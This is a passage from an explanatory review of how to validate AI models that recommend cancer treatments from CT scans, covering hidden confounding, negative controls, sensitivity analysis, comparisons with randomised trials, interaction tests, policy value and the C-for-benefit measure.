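The ordinary test ranks the model that ignores treatment higher, even though that model's true error is more than three times the other's. The weighted test estimates both errors accurately, but in this simulation the researchers knew which variables determined treatment.

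The results were less clear with real data. Boyer and colleagues predicted heart attacks and strokes in an American study with 4,149 eligible people, some of whom later started statins. The standard model had a slightly lower error than the weighted model on the ordinary test (0.069 against 0.072). But when a doubly robust method was used to estimate the errors if nobody had taken statins, the weighted model's was slightly lower (0.087 against 0.090). Three ways of estimating this error for the standard model gave 0.086, 0.090 and 0.109. These estimates should have agreed, so at least one of the models used to produce them was probably wrong.

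Survival models need an extra step because patients can change treatment during follow-up. In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) censor patients from the day they depart from the treatment under study, then give more weight to the remaining patients who resemble them. Excluding everyone who changed treatment is easier but leaves a selected group. In the paper's simulation of predictions for patients who never have treatment, this exclusion made the model's ranking of patients look better than it was and its calibration look worse.

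| Test patients | C-index | Observed risk divided by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays untreated (the truth) | 0.546 | 1.00 |
| Only those who happened to stay untreated | 0.578 | 1.15 |
| Censored and weighted | 0.547 | 1.00 |

Keogh and van Geloven used data from 43,190 people on the US liver transplant waiting list to model the risk of dying, or of becoming too ill to stay on the list, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The weighted C-index was 0.749 for predictions without a transplant and 0.561 for predictions with one, so the predictions with a transplant ranked patients only slightly better than chance.

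These tests check the prediction for each treatment separately, so good results on both do not guarantee that the predicted difference between treatments is right for each patient. This weakness may matter little for transplants, where the options differ by more than 40 points on average. It would matter far more for surgery and radiotherapy in early lung cancer, where the true difference may be a few points and small errors in both predictions could reverse the advice.

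Such tests are still new. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* covered work up to 2019 and included 13 papers. Keogh and van Geloven note that none assessed how accurate such predictions were. The tests depend on the same three conditions as the treatment comparisons, so they would miss the bias at a hospital that does not record patients' fitness.

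## Checks for bias that remains after adjustment

Researchers cannot adjust for an unrecorded confounder, but the bias it causes often shows up elsewhere in the data. Several checks can detect this bias before a trial of the model.

### Rival causal diagrams

The easiest check is to show the causal diagram to doctors who choose between the treatments and ask what else they consider. Nine chest surgeons and radiation oncologists reviewed the eligibility rules and treatment definitions for a national comparison of surgery and stereotactic radiotherapy in England. The *Surgery or radiotherapy for early-stage cancer study (SORT) target trial protocol* lists tumour location as a confounder that will probably remain, because the registry has little detail on it and a tumour near the centre of the chest may rule out stereotactic radiotherapy.

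If reviewers disagree about an arrow, researchers can repeat the analysis under each version of the diagram. *Association of Operability With Post-Treatment Mortality* (Stokes, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) shows how much one arrow can matter. In its American registry data, 0.7% of the 606 radiotherapy patients who had turned down an operation died within 90 days of radiotherapy, compared with 2.9% of the 10,593 whom doctors considered unfit for one.

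After adjustment for age, other illnesses and several other factors, the hazard ratio for death within 90 days, compared with keyhole surgery, was 0.15 for operable patients and 0.82 for inoperable ones. Most earlier comparisons left out fitness for surgery and so mixed the two groups. The 0.15 is based on only about four deaths, and neither figure covers the later years in which surgery might show a benefit.

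Doutreligne and colleagues repeated their albumin analysis with increasingly long lists of confounders, chosen with help from experts. As the list grew, the estimate approached the result from trials, which had found that albumin made no difference to deaths from sepsis on average. The team recommends treating the spread of results across all reasonable analysis choices as an extra margin of error.

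If the recommended treatment is the same under every causal diagram, the reviewers' disagreement about the diagrams doesn't affect the decision. But every diagram may omit the same confounder, so the recommendation could still be biased.

### Outcomes that the treatment cannot affect

A *negative control* is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. If the treatment still appears to affect it after adjustment, the cause must be bias or chance. For lung cancer, researchers can use deaths from unrelated illnesses, which are more common in frail patients whatever their cancer treatment.

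Spencer, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Surgery or radiotherapy for stage I lung cancer?*, compared 99 people who had stereotactic radiotherapy in Leeds with 316 who had surgery. They adjusted for characteristics such as age and a general fitness grade, but had no systematic record of other illnesses or of heart and lung function.

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio, radiotherapy against surgery | 95% confidence interval |
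|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.84 | 1.32–2.57 |
| Cancer or its treatment | 1.03 | 0.59–1.81 |
| Anything else | 2.16 | 1.41–3.32 |

Radiotherapy is unlikely to double the rate of death from causes other than cancer, so Spencer and colleagues suspect that unrecorded differences in health biased the overall comparison. A survival model trained on these records would favour surgery for the same reason.

The control is imperfect because radiation can damage the heart and lungs, and surgery removes working lung. The team counted every death without a known recurrence as unrelated to cancer, so the last row may include some recurrences that doctors missed. The 1.03 also does not prove that the two treatments control cancer equally well. Its interval is wide, and patients who die of heart disease can no longer die of cancer, which lowers the number of cancer deaths in the less healthy group. A standard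 Cox model, which handles those deaths differently, gave 1.27.

Some registry results are implausible enough to reveal remaining bias without a statistical test. In one American study, men who had surgery for prostate cancer lived longer than similar men without cancer. Removing a cancer cannot make someone healthier than never having had it, so surgeons must have been choosing men who were healthier than their records showed.

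A team with a CT model could train the same network, with the same adjustment, to predict deaths from unrelated causes under each treatment. A large predicted difference would mean that the adjustment had failed. A small difference would suggest that the adjustment had accounted for general health, but not that it had accounted for confounders that affect only cancer deaths, such as undetected spread to the lymph nodes. If few patients died from unrelated causes, the check could also miss a serious bias.

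### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

In a *sensitivity analysis*, researchers calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to reverse the conclusion. This could be applied to the result of *Surgery Versus Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy for Early-Stage Non-small Cell Lung Cancer (NSCLC)* (Bin Sumaida, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025), a review of 41 studies, all but one of them non-randomised. The review found a pooled hazard ratio for death of 1.39 in favour of surgery. Most of the studies had matched patients on recorded characteristics.

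Suppose that some patients are unfit for surgery in ways the matching missed, and that they die at $k$ times the rate of other patients under either treatment. If $p_R$ is the share of radiotherapy patients who are unfit and $p_S$ the share of surgical patients, then two equally good treatments would appear to have a hazard ratio of

$$\frac{1 + p_R(k-1)}{1 + p_S(k-1)}$$

(This is exact only at the start of follow-up, because unfit patients die sooner and the mix then changes.)

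In the data of Stokes and colleagues, doctors had judged 95% of the radiotherapy patients unfit for surgery. If no surgical patients were unfit, and unfit patients die at $k$ times the rate of the others, the formula gives a bias factor of $1 + 0.95(k-1)$. This equals the observed hazard ratio of 1.39 when $k$ is 1.41. If $k$ is higher, radiotherapy is better on average. If unfit patients die at twice the rate of the others, for example, the corrected hazard ratio is 1.39 ÷ 1.95 = 0.71.

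A more even mix of patients would require a stronger confounder:

| Unfit among radiotherapy patients | Unfit among surgical patients | Value of $k$ that cancels surgery's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 1.41 |
| 50% | 0% | 1.78 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.08 |
| 30% | 10% | 3.42 |

The 90-day death rate after radiotherapy was about four times as high in unfit patients as in operable ones. That ratio covers only early deaths, and matching would have removed part of the difference. Still, a confounder could plausibly be strong enough to reverse the pooled result, so the result only weakly supports a model that recommends surgery.

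Researchers can apply the same correction to each recommendation. Suppose a model predicts a hazard ratio of 1.2 in favour of surgery for one patient and 2.5 for another. With $k$ at 1.5 and the shares in the first row, the corrected ratios are 0.81 and 1.69, so the advice changes only for the first patient. A team could report the percentage of its recommendations that would change at each value of $k$.

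Advice that stays the same at a large $k$ may still be wrong. The calculation covers only one hypothetical confounder, but several weaker ones could have a large combined effect. It also assumes that the bias is the same in every kind of patient, and it does not address design errors such as immortal time bias.

### Agreement between cancer registries and trials

If trials have measured the average difference between two treatments, researchers can compare it with the model's average predicted effect in patients similar to those in the trials. A mismatch may mean that bias remains, although it could also arise because the patients differ. Cancer registry studies, which adjust for recorded characteristics much as many models do, often produce estimates that disagree with trial results.

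*Comparison of Population-Based Observational Studies With Randomized Trials in Oncology* (Soni, Hartman and colleagues, 2019) matched 350 published treatment comparisons from American registries to 121 trials. A pair counted as agreeing if both found a significant survival benefit for the same treatment, or if neither found a significant difference. *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Kumar, Guss and colleagues, 2020) instead started from 141 trials and imitated each one with registry data, using the same methods throughout.

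| | Soni, all comparisons | Soni, rigorous and well matched | Kumar, adjusted regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 350 | 238 | 141 |
| Same conclusion as the trial | 40% | 40% | 46% |
| Hazard ratio inside the trial's 95% interval | 62% | 64% | 70% |
| Correlation with the trials' hazard ratios | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

(Not every pair in the first two columns had the hazard ratios needed for the last two rows, and the two teams calculated correlation differently.)

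The figures for matching conclusions make registry studies look worse than they are. A small difference can be statistically significant in a registry analysis of thousands of patients but not in a trial of a few hundred, even if both estimate the same effect. Comparing hazard ratios is a fairer test. If a registry study and a trial estimated the same effect with equal precision, the registry's hazard ratio would fall inside the trial's confidence interval 83% of the time, and more often if the registry study was more precise. The actual figures of 62–70% are clearly lower.

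Soni and colleagues found that neither adjusting for other illnesses nor using more advanced statistical methods made agreement more likely. They suggested that journals might favour registry studies with striking results, since 68% of the registry comparisons reported a significant difference in survival, compared with 31% of the trials. Journproper selection cannot be the whole explanation, because Kumar and colleagues ran all their registry analyses themselves and found a significant difference in 57 of the 92 cases where the trial had found none.

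Missing information about patients' health is a more likely cause. The registry that Kumar and colleagues used does not record how active patients are. Adjusting for what it does record raised the share of hazard ratios inside the trial's confidence interval only from 56% to 70%. Hospital records that include lung function and doctors' notes might allow better adjustment. But Voelskow, Garcia-Albeniz and colleagues (2025) note in *Trastuzumab in early curative breast cancer* that comparisons with trials are still rare in cancer research.

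### Trials of surgery against radiotherapy

A model that recommends surgery or radiotherapy for early lung cancer cannot be checked against a reliable trial result, because four trials closed early, including the two whose pooled result favoured radiotherapy.

*Stereotactic Ablative Radiotherapy for Operable Stage I Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Chang, Mehran and colleagues, 2021) describes a revised form of STARS, one of the pooled trials, in which every patient had radiotherapy. The comparison group was matched surgical patients, so the study was not randomised. According to the medical news site POCN, ten-year survival was 69% with radiotherapy and 66% with surgery, with 80 patients in each group. The hazard ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.44. The study's limit for calling radiotherapy "noninferior" was 1.965, so radiotherapy could have met it with a substantially higher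 death rate than surgery.

Two larger randomised trials are under way. VALOR, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, plans to include 670 patients. A copy of its registry entry, Tundra Space's *Veterans Affairs Lung Cancer Surgery Or Stereotactic Radiotherapy*, listed it as recruiting in February 2026, with completion expected in March 2034. STABLE-MATES compares radiotherapy with removing less than a whole lobe in people for whom surgery is possible but risky, with three-year survival as the main outcome. The SORT protocol reported in 2025 that STABLE-MATES had finished enrolling, but DataLookout's *JoLT-Ca Sublobar Resection (SR) Versus Stereotactic Ablative Radiotherapy (SAbR) for Lung Cancer*, a copy of a registry entry last amended in April 2026, still lists it as recruiting, with 272 participants.

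The largest recent evidence comes from SORT, an observational study. It used an *instrumental variable*, something that influences which treatment patients get but affects their survival in no other way. The instrument was regional practice, since some English cancer networks use radiotherapy more than others. Suppose one network gives radiotherapy to 30% of patients and another to 10%, and three-year mortality is 23.0% and 21.2% respectively. If the networks are otherwise alike, giving radiotherapy to an extra 20% of patients raised mortality by 1.8 percentage points, so receiving radiotherapy raises mortality by 1.8 ÷ 0.2 = 9 percentage points.

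Comparing regions avoids the bias from doctors choosing fitter patients for surgery within each region, but it magnifies the error from any other difference between the regions. If the first network's patients were slightly sicker, and this explained 1 of the 1.8 points, the true effect would be 4 points instead of 9.

*Abstract Book PART I* (2026), from the congress of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society, gives SORT's results for 12,546 patients. Before adjustment, three-year mortality was 39.4% with radiotherapy and 19.8% with surgery. After adjustment, it was 30.3% and 21.6%. The adjusted difference was 8.8 points (95% interval 1.4 to 16.2). Deaths from lung cancer account for 6.1 points, which leaves about 2.7 for other causes. Treated as a negative control, the difference in deaths from other causes may be a sign of leftover confounding, though it could also reflect chance or side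 effects.

The full study appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. LSHTM, the London university that led it, says in *Surgery offers best survival for early-stage lung cancer, study finds* (2026) that surgery should remain the main treatment for people suited to both surgery and radiotherapy, but that radiotherapy may work as well for people aged 80 or over. A CT model that usually recommends surgery therefore agrees with SORT, and one that usually recommends radiotherapy agrees with the small pooled trials. Until VALOR and STABLE-MATES report, neither match is strong evidence for or against the model.

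### Opposite advice with the same average

Even a precise trial result would test only the model's average treatment effect. *Stage I non-small cell lung cancer* (ESLUNG group, 2026) compared keyhole removal of a lobe with stereotactic radiotherapy. The hazard ratio was 0.61 for patients with good lung function, favouring surgery, and 1.50 for those with poorer lung function, favouring radiotherapy. These results are observational, both intervals include 1, and the group asks for confirmation in other studies. But if the pattern is real, the average hazard ratio over all patients could be close to 1 even though each treatment is substantially better for one of the groups.

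A model can predict the correct average treatment effect and still recommend the worse treatment for every patient. Suppose half of patients have good lungs, and surgery raises their five-year survival by 10 percentage points but lowers survival by 10 points in the other half. A model that reverses the two groups would still predict an average effect of zero, as a perfect trial would find. To detect this error, researchers would have to compare survival between treatments among patients with the same predicted benefit, preferably within a randomised trial.

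### Altering the scan

Other checks look for image features that should not influence the advice. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) warn that a network meant to detect pneumonia could rely on marks from the imaging device. They write that it is still largely unknown whether imaging networks learn causes or only stable correlations, and that the usual tests measure accuracy instead.

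Researchers can test a treatment model by editing one feature of a scan and recalculating the predictions for both treatments. The figures below are invented.

| Scan | Predicted survival with surgery | Predicted survival with radiotherapy | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 66% | surgery |
| Tumour enlarged | 58% | 54% | surgery |
| Scanner table erased | 66% | 68% | radiotherapy |
| Muscle reduced | 57% | 60% | radiotherapy |

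Enlarging the tumour lowers predicted survival equally under both treatments, so it changes the prognosis but not the advice. Erasing the scanner table changes the advice, which is clearly a fault. Editing the muscle also changes the advice, but the edit alone can't show whether it should. Frail people may really do worse after surgery, or the network may have learned how the hospital's surgeons chose their patients.

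The edit itself may also change the network's predictions. A blank patch where the table used to be is unlike anything in the training scans, so researchers should make a similar edit in a part of the image that should be irrelevant to survival and check whether the predictions change. Body composition is especially hard to edit realistically because muscle loss usually comes with changes in fat, and often in the lungs. Reducing the muscle alone can produce a body that no real patient has.

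A model can pass all these tests by ignoring the image. The model from the fit-and-frail hospital takes only the treatment as input, so it will recommend surgery no matter how the scan is edited. Even for a network that uses the image, the tests cover only the features that someone thought to alter. After the table is removed from the scan, the network may still use slice thickness to identify that the scan came from the radiotherapy department.

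### What heat maps leave out

A *heat map* colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the network's output. One common method calculates how much the output would change if each voxel were slightly brighter. The map can expose a crude fault, such as a network that relies on the scanner table. But researchers often draw the map for predicted risk, and a region can strongly influence risk without affecting the difference between treatments.

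A heat map centred on the tumour does not rule out bias, because it shows only where the network found the information it used, and the same location can hold both a harmless feature and a misleading one. In the 2019 lung-nodule simulation, the ordinary network's estimate was biased because it used the nodule's size, and its map would probably have been centred on the nodule. The corrected network used the density pattern of the same nodule, so the two maps might look much alike.

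More detailed heat maps would not solve this. Two hospitals could have identical scans and records even if muscle loss itself shortened life at one and was only a sign of a lung disease that shortened life at the other. Identical training on either hospital's data would produce the same network and the same heat maps, but a drug that rebuilt muscle would prolong life only at the first hospital. Similarly, a heat map that highlights muscle cannot show whether muscular patients lived longer after surgery because the operation suited them or because surgeons had chosen the healthiest among them.

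## Testing a model on data from randomised trials

The best existing test of a model's treatment advice is to run the model on saved pre-treatment scans from a finished randomised trial and compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. Researchers then don't need to recruit new patients and follow them for years. Because the trial assigned treatments at random, doctors' reasons for preferring one treatment can't distort the comparison, even if nobody recorded those reasons.

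The model from the fit-and-frail hospital would pass every ordinary validation but fail this test. Its predictions would be 12 points too high for surgery and 12 points too low for radiotherapy, and researchers would see both errors even if nobody had measured fitness in the trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers can therefore use trial data and the usual measures of accuracy to check predictions under intervention.

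### Prognostic and predictive markers

A *prognostic marker* identifies patients who will do badly, whereas a *predictive marker* identifies patients who gain more from one treatment than from another. Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, write that researchers often confuse the two by describing a model associated with survival as predicting response to treatment.

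The table shows one marker of each kind in an invented trial of a new treatment against an old one.

| Marker | Score | Five-year survival, old treatment | Five-year survival, new treatment | Hazard ratio, new against old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prognostic | high | 40% | 53% | 0.70 |
| Prognostic | low | 70% | 78% | 0.70 |
| Predictive | high | 55% | 74% | 0.50 |
| Predictive | low | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

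An *interaction test* separates the two. Researchers fit a Cox model with the treatment, the marker and their product:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{\beta_T T + \beta_m m + \beta_{Tm} T m}$$

Here $T$ is 1 for the new treatment and $m$ is 1 for a high score. The treatment's hazard ratio is $e^{\beta_T}$ for patients with a low score and $e^{\beta_T + \beta_{Tm}}$ for those with a high score, so $e^{\beta_{Tm}}$ is the second divided by the first. This ratio equals 1 for the prognostic marker above and 0.50 for the predictive one. The test is whether its estimate is further from 1 than chance would explain.

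A model can improve survival by choosing between treatments only if the better treatment differs between patients. A clear interaction does not guarantee this. If the hazard ratios were 0.5 in one group and 0.8 in the other, the new treatment would be better for both.

The test result also depends on the scale used to measure the treatment effect. The prognostic marker in the table shows no interaction on the hazard ratio scale, yet patients with a high score gain 13 percentage points and the others gain 8, because the same relative effect produces a larger absolute gain in people at higher risk.

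### Significance in one group and not in the other

Many papers skip the interaction test and conclude that two groups differ because a treatment or score had a significant effect in one but not in the other. Suppose a treatment lowers the death rate by 30% in everyone, and a trial records 200 deaths among patients with a high score and 50 among those with a low score.

| Score | Deaths | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
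|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 0.70 | 0.53–0.92 | 0.01 |
| Low | 50 | 0.70 | 0.40–1.22 | 0.21 |

The effect is identical in both rows. The second is not significant only because fewer patients died.

In *Correlation of the combination of CT-derived tumor texture and vessel tortuosity* (2024), Mutha, Khorrami and colleagues tested a CT score that combines tumour texture with how twisted the nearby blood vessels are. They used part of CheckMate 227, a large trial of immunotherapy against chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer. The score was significantly associated with survival in 178 immunotherapy patients (hazard ratio 0.46, interval 0.29 to 0.74) but not in 36 chemotherapy patients (1.51, interval 0.68 to 3.42). They conclude from this difference that the score predicts response to immunotherapy over chemotherapy.

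They report no interaction test, but the published intervals allow a rough one. Dividing 0.46 by 1.51 gives 0.30, with an interval from about 0.12 to 0.77, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The timing of the scans is a bigger problem. The score measures the change between a scan before treatment and one six weeks into it, so it partly reflects how the tumour responded to the drug the patient was already taking. High-scoring patients on immunotherapy are therefore not comparable with high-scoring patients on chemotherapy, even though the drugs were assigned at random. A doctor choosing the first treatment also wouldn't have the second scan. The score predicted tumour response at least as well in the chemotherapy patients (AUC 0.74) as in the immunotherapy patients (0.68), which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion.

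In *Baseline tumour vessel perfusion as a non-invasive predictive biomarker* (2024), Liu, Ma and colleagues avoided the timing problem by using only scans taken before treatment. They used data from ORIENT-11, a trial that added an immunotherapy drug to chemotherapy for lung cancer. They divided each tumour on the scan into concentric layers 1 mm thick and measured how brightly contrast dye showed up in the outer layers, as a sign of blood flow. This predefined measurement involves no neural network. It predicted response with an AUC of 0.70 in 129 patients who had the combination and 0.54 in 76 who had chemotherapy alone.

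By a rough calculation, the gap of 0.16 is about twice its standard error, so it is borderline statistically significant. It is probably also an overestimate, because the team chose which layers to use by how well they tracked survival in the immunotherapy patients. All 99 patients in the outside validation group had immunotherapy, so that group could not show whether the measurement distinguishes between treatments.

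Tumour size showed a similar pattern in the same trial. Patients with smaller tumours lived significantly longer in the immunotherapy group but not in the chemotherapy group. Liu and colleagues called blood flow predictive but size only prognostic, because size did not predict response. They could have used an interaction test for both measures to check whether the difference in survival between the treatments varied with each one.

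An apparent difference in treatment effect may not be statistically significant when researchers test it. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) cites ARTSCAN III, a trial of two drugs given with radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. An immune score separated patients with good and poor outcomes within the treatment groups, but its interaction with treatment was not significant.

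### The value of following the model

An interaction test shows only whether treatment effects differ, whereas the policy value shows how much survival the model's advice would add. A hypothetical trial randomly assigns 500 patients to treatment A and 500 to treatment B. The model, which had no part in the trial, recommends A for 40% of the patients and B for the rest.

| Model's recommendation | Patients given A | Alive at five years | Patients given B | Alive at five years |
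|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 140 (70%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| B | 300 | 186 (62%) | 300 | 204 (68%) |

By chance, 500 patients got the treatment that the model recommends. Of these, 140 + 204 = 344 survived, so the value of following the model is 68.8%. The same figure comes from weighting the groups by size:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Follow the model:}\quad & 0.4 \times 70 + 0.6 \times 68 = 68.8\% \\
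\text{A for everyone:}\quad & 0.4 \times 70 + 0.6 \times 62 = 65.2\% \\
\text{B for everyone:}\quad & 0.4 \times 60 + 0.6 \times 68 = 64.8\%
\end{aligned}$$

If the trial had assigned twice as many patients to A as to B, each B patient would need twice the weight of each A patient. With long follow-up and censoring, researchers would use estimated survival curves instead of simple counts.

The model's advice should be compared with giving every patient the better single treatment, here A. The gain over A is 3.6 points. The gap between patients who did and did not get the recommended treatment is larger, at 7.6 points (68.8% against 61.2%), because it compares following the model's advice with giving every patient the opposite, which nobody proposes.

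Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the gain by *bootstrapping*. They draw 1,000 patients from the trial at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the gain, and do this many times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In this example, a direct calculation gives a gain of 3.6 points with an interval from −1.0 to 8.2. The interval includes zero, so the trial does not establish that the model is better than giving everyone A. The interaction is still significant, because A is 10 points better in one group and 6 points worse in the other, a difference of 16 points with an interval from 4 to 28. A paper could therefore correctly report a predictive marker and still have weak evidence that using it would help.

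Even a reliable policy value applies only if doctors and patients follow the model's advice. The next section covers trials that randomise access to a model, which measure outcomes when doctors and patients don't always follow it.

### Why the trial must be new to the model

The calculation is valid only if nobody used the trial data to build the model. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, and 65% of patients survive with either. A researcher sorts the 1,000 trial patients into ten equal groups by the appearance of their scans, and recommends whichever treatment did better in each group. With only 50 patients per treatment in a group, one treatment will nearly always look better by luck. If the researcher tests this advice on the same patients, estimated survival under the advice will average 68.8%, the same figure as in the example above, even though following it would not improve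 survival.

A neural network can divide patients into far more than ten groups, so it can produce larger false gains. Choosing the cut-off for a score, or the best of several scores, has the same effect on a smaller scale. Bertolaccini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify the interaction test before they see the results.

If only one trial exists, researchers can use *cross-validation*. They split the patients into, for example, five parts, train the model on four, make predictions for the fifth, and repeat until every patient has a prediction from a model trained without their data. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* (2023) recommends this as an easy way to get fair predictions of benefit. Cross-validation leaves less data for training, and it can't show whether the model works on patients from outside the trial.

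### Comparing predicted and observed benefit

A model may also predict how much each patient will gain from one treatment over another, which matters when one has worse side effects. Researchers have to check these predictions in groups, for example by sorting trial patients into quarters by predicted benefit and comparing survival between the treatments within each quarter. If the model predicts a gain of 10 percentage points for the top quarter, the observed gain in survival there should be about 10 points. But in a trial of 1,000 patients, each quarter has only about 125 patients per treatment, so the observed gain is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

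Another check is to rank patients by predicted benefit and plot the average treatment effect in the top tenth, the top fifth and so on. If the model's ranking were useless, the curve would be flat. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy* (2026) used such a curve for a kidney disease. In the policy example, A's advantage would be 10 points among the 40% of patients for whom the model recommends it and 0.4 points among all patients.

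The most common single measure is the *C-for-benefit*, which van Klaveren and colleagues proposed in 2018. It adapts the C-index to treatment effects. Researchers pair each treated patient with a similar untreated one and score the pair +1 if only the treated patient had a good outcome, −1 if only the untreated one did, and 0 if both had the same outcome.

| Pair | Predicted benefit | Treated patient | Untreated patient | Observed benefit |
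|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 points | alive | dead | +1 |
| 2 | +10 points | alive | alive | 0 |
| 3 | +5 points | alive | dead | +1 |
| 4 | −5 points | dead | alive | −1 |

They then compare every two pairs that have different observed benefits, as *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* (2023) describes. This excludes the comparison of pairs 1 and 3, which have the same observed benefit. The model ranks four of the remaining five comparisons correctly and one incorrectly (it ranks pair 2 above pair 3), so its C-for-benefit is 0.8. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

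For survival times, the pair scores +1 if the untreated patient died first. According to *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* (2025), a pair scores 0 if the patient with the shorter follow-up was censored. If one patient moved away after a month while the other was still being followed, the pair therefore counts as showing no benefit, even though nobody knows whether treatment helped.

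*Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination* (Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) shows that a perfect model can score worse than guessing on this measure. The example is surgery for breast tumours, half low-grade and half high-grade.

| Tumour | Surgery harms | No difference | Surgery helps | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade | 25% | 1% | 74% | 49 points |
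| High-grade | 14% | 18% | 68% | 54 points |

A perfect model predicts more benefit for high-grade tumours. But if we pick one high-grade and one low-grade patient at random, the low-grade patient is slightly more likely to have the better result (24% against 22%), because surgery helps more low-grade patients. The C-for-benefit counts only which patient had the better result, not by how much, so the perfect model scores 0.491. In a search through many such examples, the lowest score for a perfect model was 0.419.

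Xia and colleagues also object that the measure depends on how strongly a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related, which researchers cannot learn from any trial. They add that it depends on whether researchers pair patients by their characteristics or by their predicted benefit. In the team's calculations, the two pairing methods usually gave results within 0.05 of each other but differed by as much as 0.25.

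Even very useful models get low scores. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 60% to 70% in half of patients and lowers it from 70% to 60% in the other half. A model that always identifies which patients benefit would raise overall survival from 65% to 70%, a large gain by the standards of cancer treatment. If the outcomes of paired patients are otherwise unrelated, its C-for-benefit would be only 0.56, because most individual outcomes depend on chance. A score near 0.55 can therefore come from a valuable model or a worthless one, and a trial of a few hundred patients is too small to distinguish them.

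Xia and colleagues suggest instead measuring how widely the predicted benefits vary. This avoids the pairing, but a model can predict widely varying benefits that are all wrong, so researchers would have to check calibration first. The policy value is easier to interpret than either measure because it is in units that patients care about.

### How many patients an interaction needs

Researchers usually design a trial to detect its average effect, which leaves it too small for interactions. Let $V$ be the variance of the estimated effect, the square of its standard error. If a marker splits the patients into equal halves, the estimate in each half rests on half the data and has a variance of $2V$. The interaction is the difference between the two estimates, so its variance is

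$$2V + 2V = 4V$$

A trial therefore needs four times as many patients to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and 16 times as many to detect one half as large. If only 20% of patients have the marker, the variance is $V/0.2 + V/0.8 = 6.25V$, so the trial needs 6.25 times as many patients to detect an interaction as large as the main effect.

A survival trial needs about 380 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 0.75. To have the same chance of detecting that the hazard ratio in one half of patients is 0.75 times that in the other, it needs about 1,500. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that measuring effects separately in every relevant subgroup would require an infeasible number of patients.

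This limits what the trials of surgery against radiotherapy can show. If a CT model's advice raised five-year survival by 3.6 points, as in the policy example, an estimate of that gain from the 670 patients planned for VALOR would be uncertain by about 5.6 points either way. Researchers could pool VALOR with other trials if those trials kept their scans.

### CT networks tested on trial data

Few studies have tested CT networks on randomised data, and the clearest example concerns stroke. *Outcome prediction and individualized treatment effect estimation* (Herzog, Bühler and colleagues, 2025) used data from the MR CLEAN trial, which tested *thrombectomy*, the removal of a clot from a blocked brain artery through a tube. The trial randomly assigned 500 patients to usual care with or without the procedure, and 449 of them had usable CT scans. The team processed the scans with two networks pretrained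 on large CT collections, then combined the outputs with clinical data such as age and stroke severity.

The outcome was whether the patient could live independently after the stroke. In cross-validation, the model reached an AUC of 0.719 with clinical data alone and 0.737 with the better type of scan added, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The C-for-benefit was between 0.55 and 0.57 for every version, with confidence intervals running from about 0.48 to 0.64.

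The design made a high score unlikely. The original trial had found no significant interactions, so the team gave the model a single weight for treatment, much like the 2019 lung-nodule network. Such a model predicts some benefit for everyone and can never advise against thrombectomy on the grounds that it would do harm. The paper also describes the predicted benefits as well calibrated on average, but they fell short of the observed benefit by about 7 points, when the observed benefit was only 14. (The interval for this shortfall just includes zero.)

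Most CT studies of immunotherapy for lung cancer include only patients who received it. *Towards a survival risk prediction model for metastatic NSCLC patients on durvalumab* (2024) reports a C-index of 0.66 in 917 patients, all of whom took the same immunotherapy drug. A blood-vessel score in OncoDaily's *QVT Score In NSCLC Immunotherapy* (2026) comes from 682 people who all had immunotherapy. These scores are therefore only prognostic, meaning they predict outcomes without showing whether immunotherapy would improve them.

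*Deep-learning CT biomarker improves early efficacy detection* (2026) used data from a randomised lung cancer trial to test whether a network that compares successive scans could detect a drug's effect sooner than the usual measures. This could make drug trials faster, but the method uses scans to measure outcomes, so it does not help doctors decide which patients should get the drug.

The evidence for stomach and throat cancer comes from hospital records. The chemotherapy advice from Jiang and colleagues' stomach cancer network has not been tested on data from a randomised trial, and the large throat cancer study described earlier tested only prognosis. *Non-invasive measurement of tumor immune microenvironment and prediction of survival* (2022) tested for an interaction between chemotherapy and a score from combined PET and CT scans of stomach cancer. In stage II disease, the hazard ratio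 for chemotherapy was 0.21 with a high score and 1.80 with a low one (p = 0.008 for the interaction), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But doctors and patients had chosen who got chemotherapy, and if they chose differently in the two groups, that might explain the difference. An interaction test cannot rule this out.

Researchers have also tested models that read tissue slides on data from randomised trials, with similar gaps. In 2026 AACR, a US cancer research society, published a statement that Path-IO, a lung cancer model, was the first of its kind "rigorously validated" in both a phase III randomised trial and hospital patients. Bertolaccini and colleagues point out that the trial compared one immunotherapy drug with a combination of two. It therefore can't show which patients should have immunotherapy alone and which should have it with chemotherapy, which is a more common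 decision. The published abstract also lacks the interaction estimate needed to show that the model's score can guide treatment.

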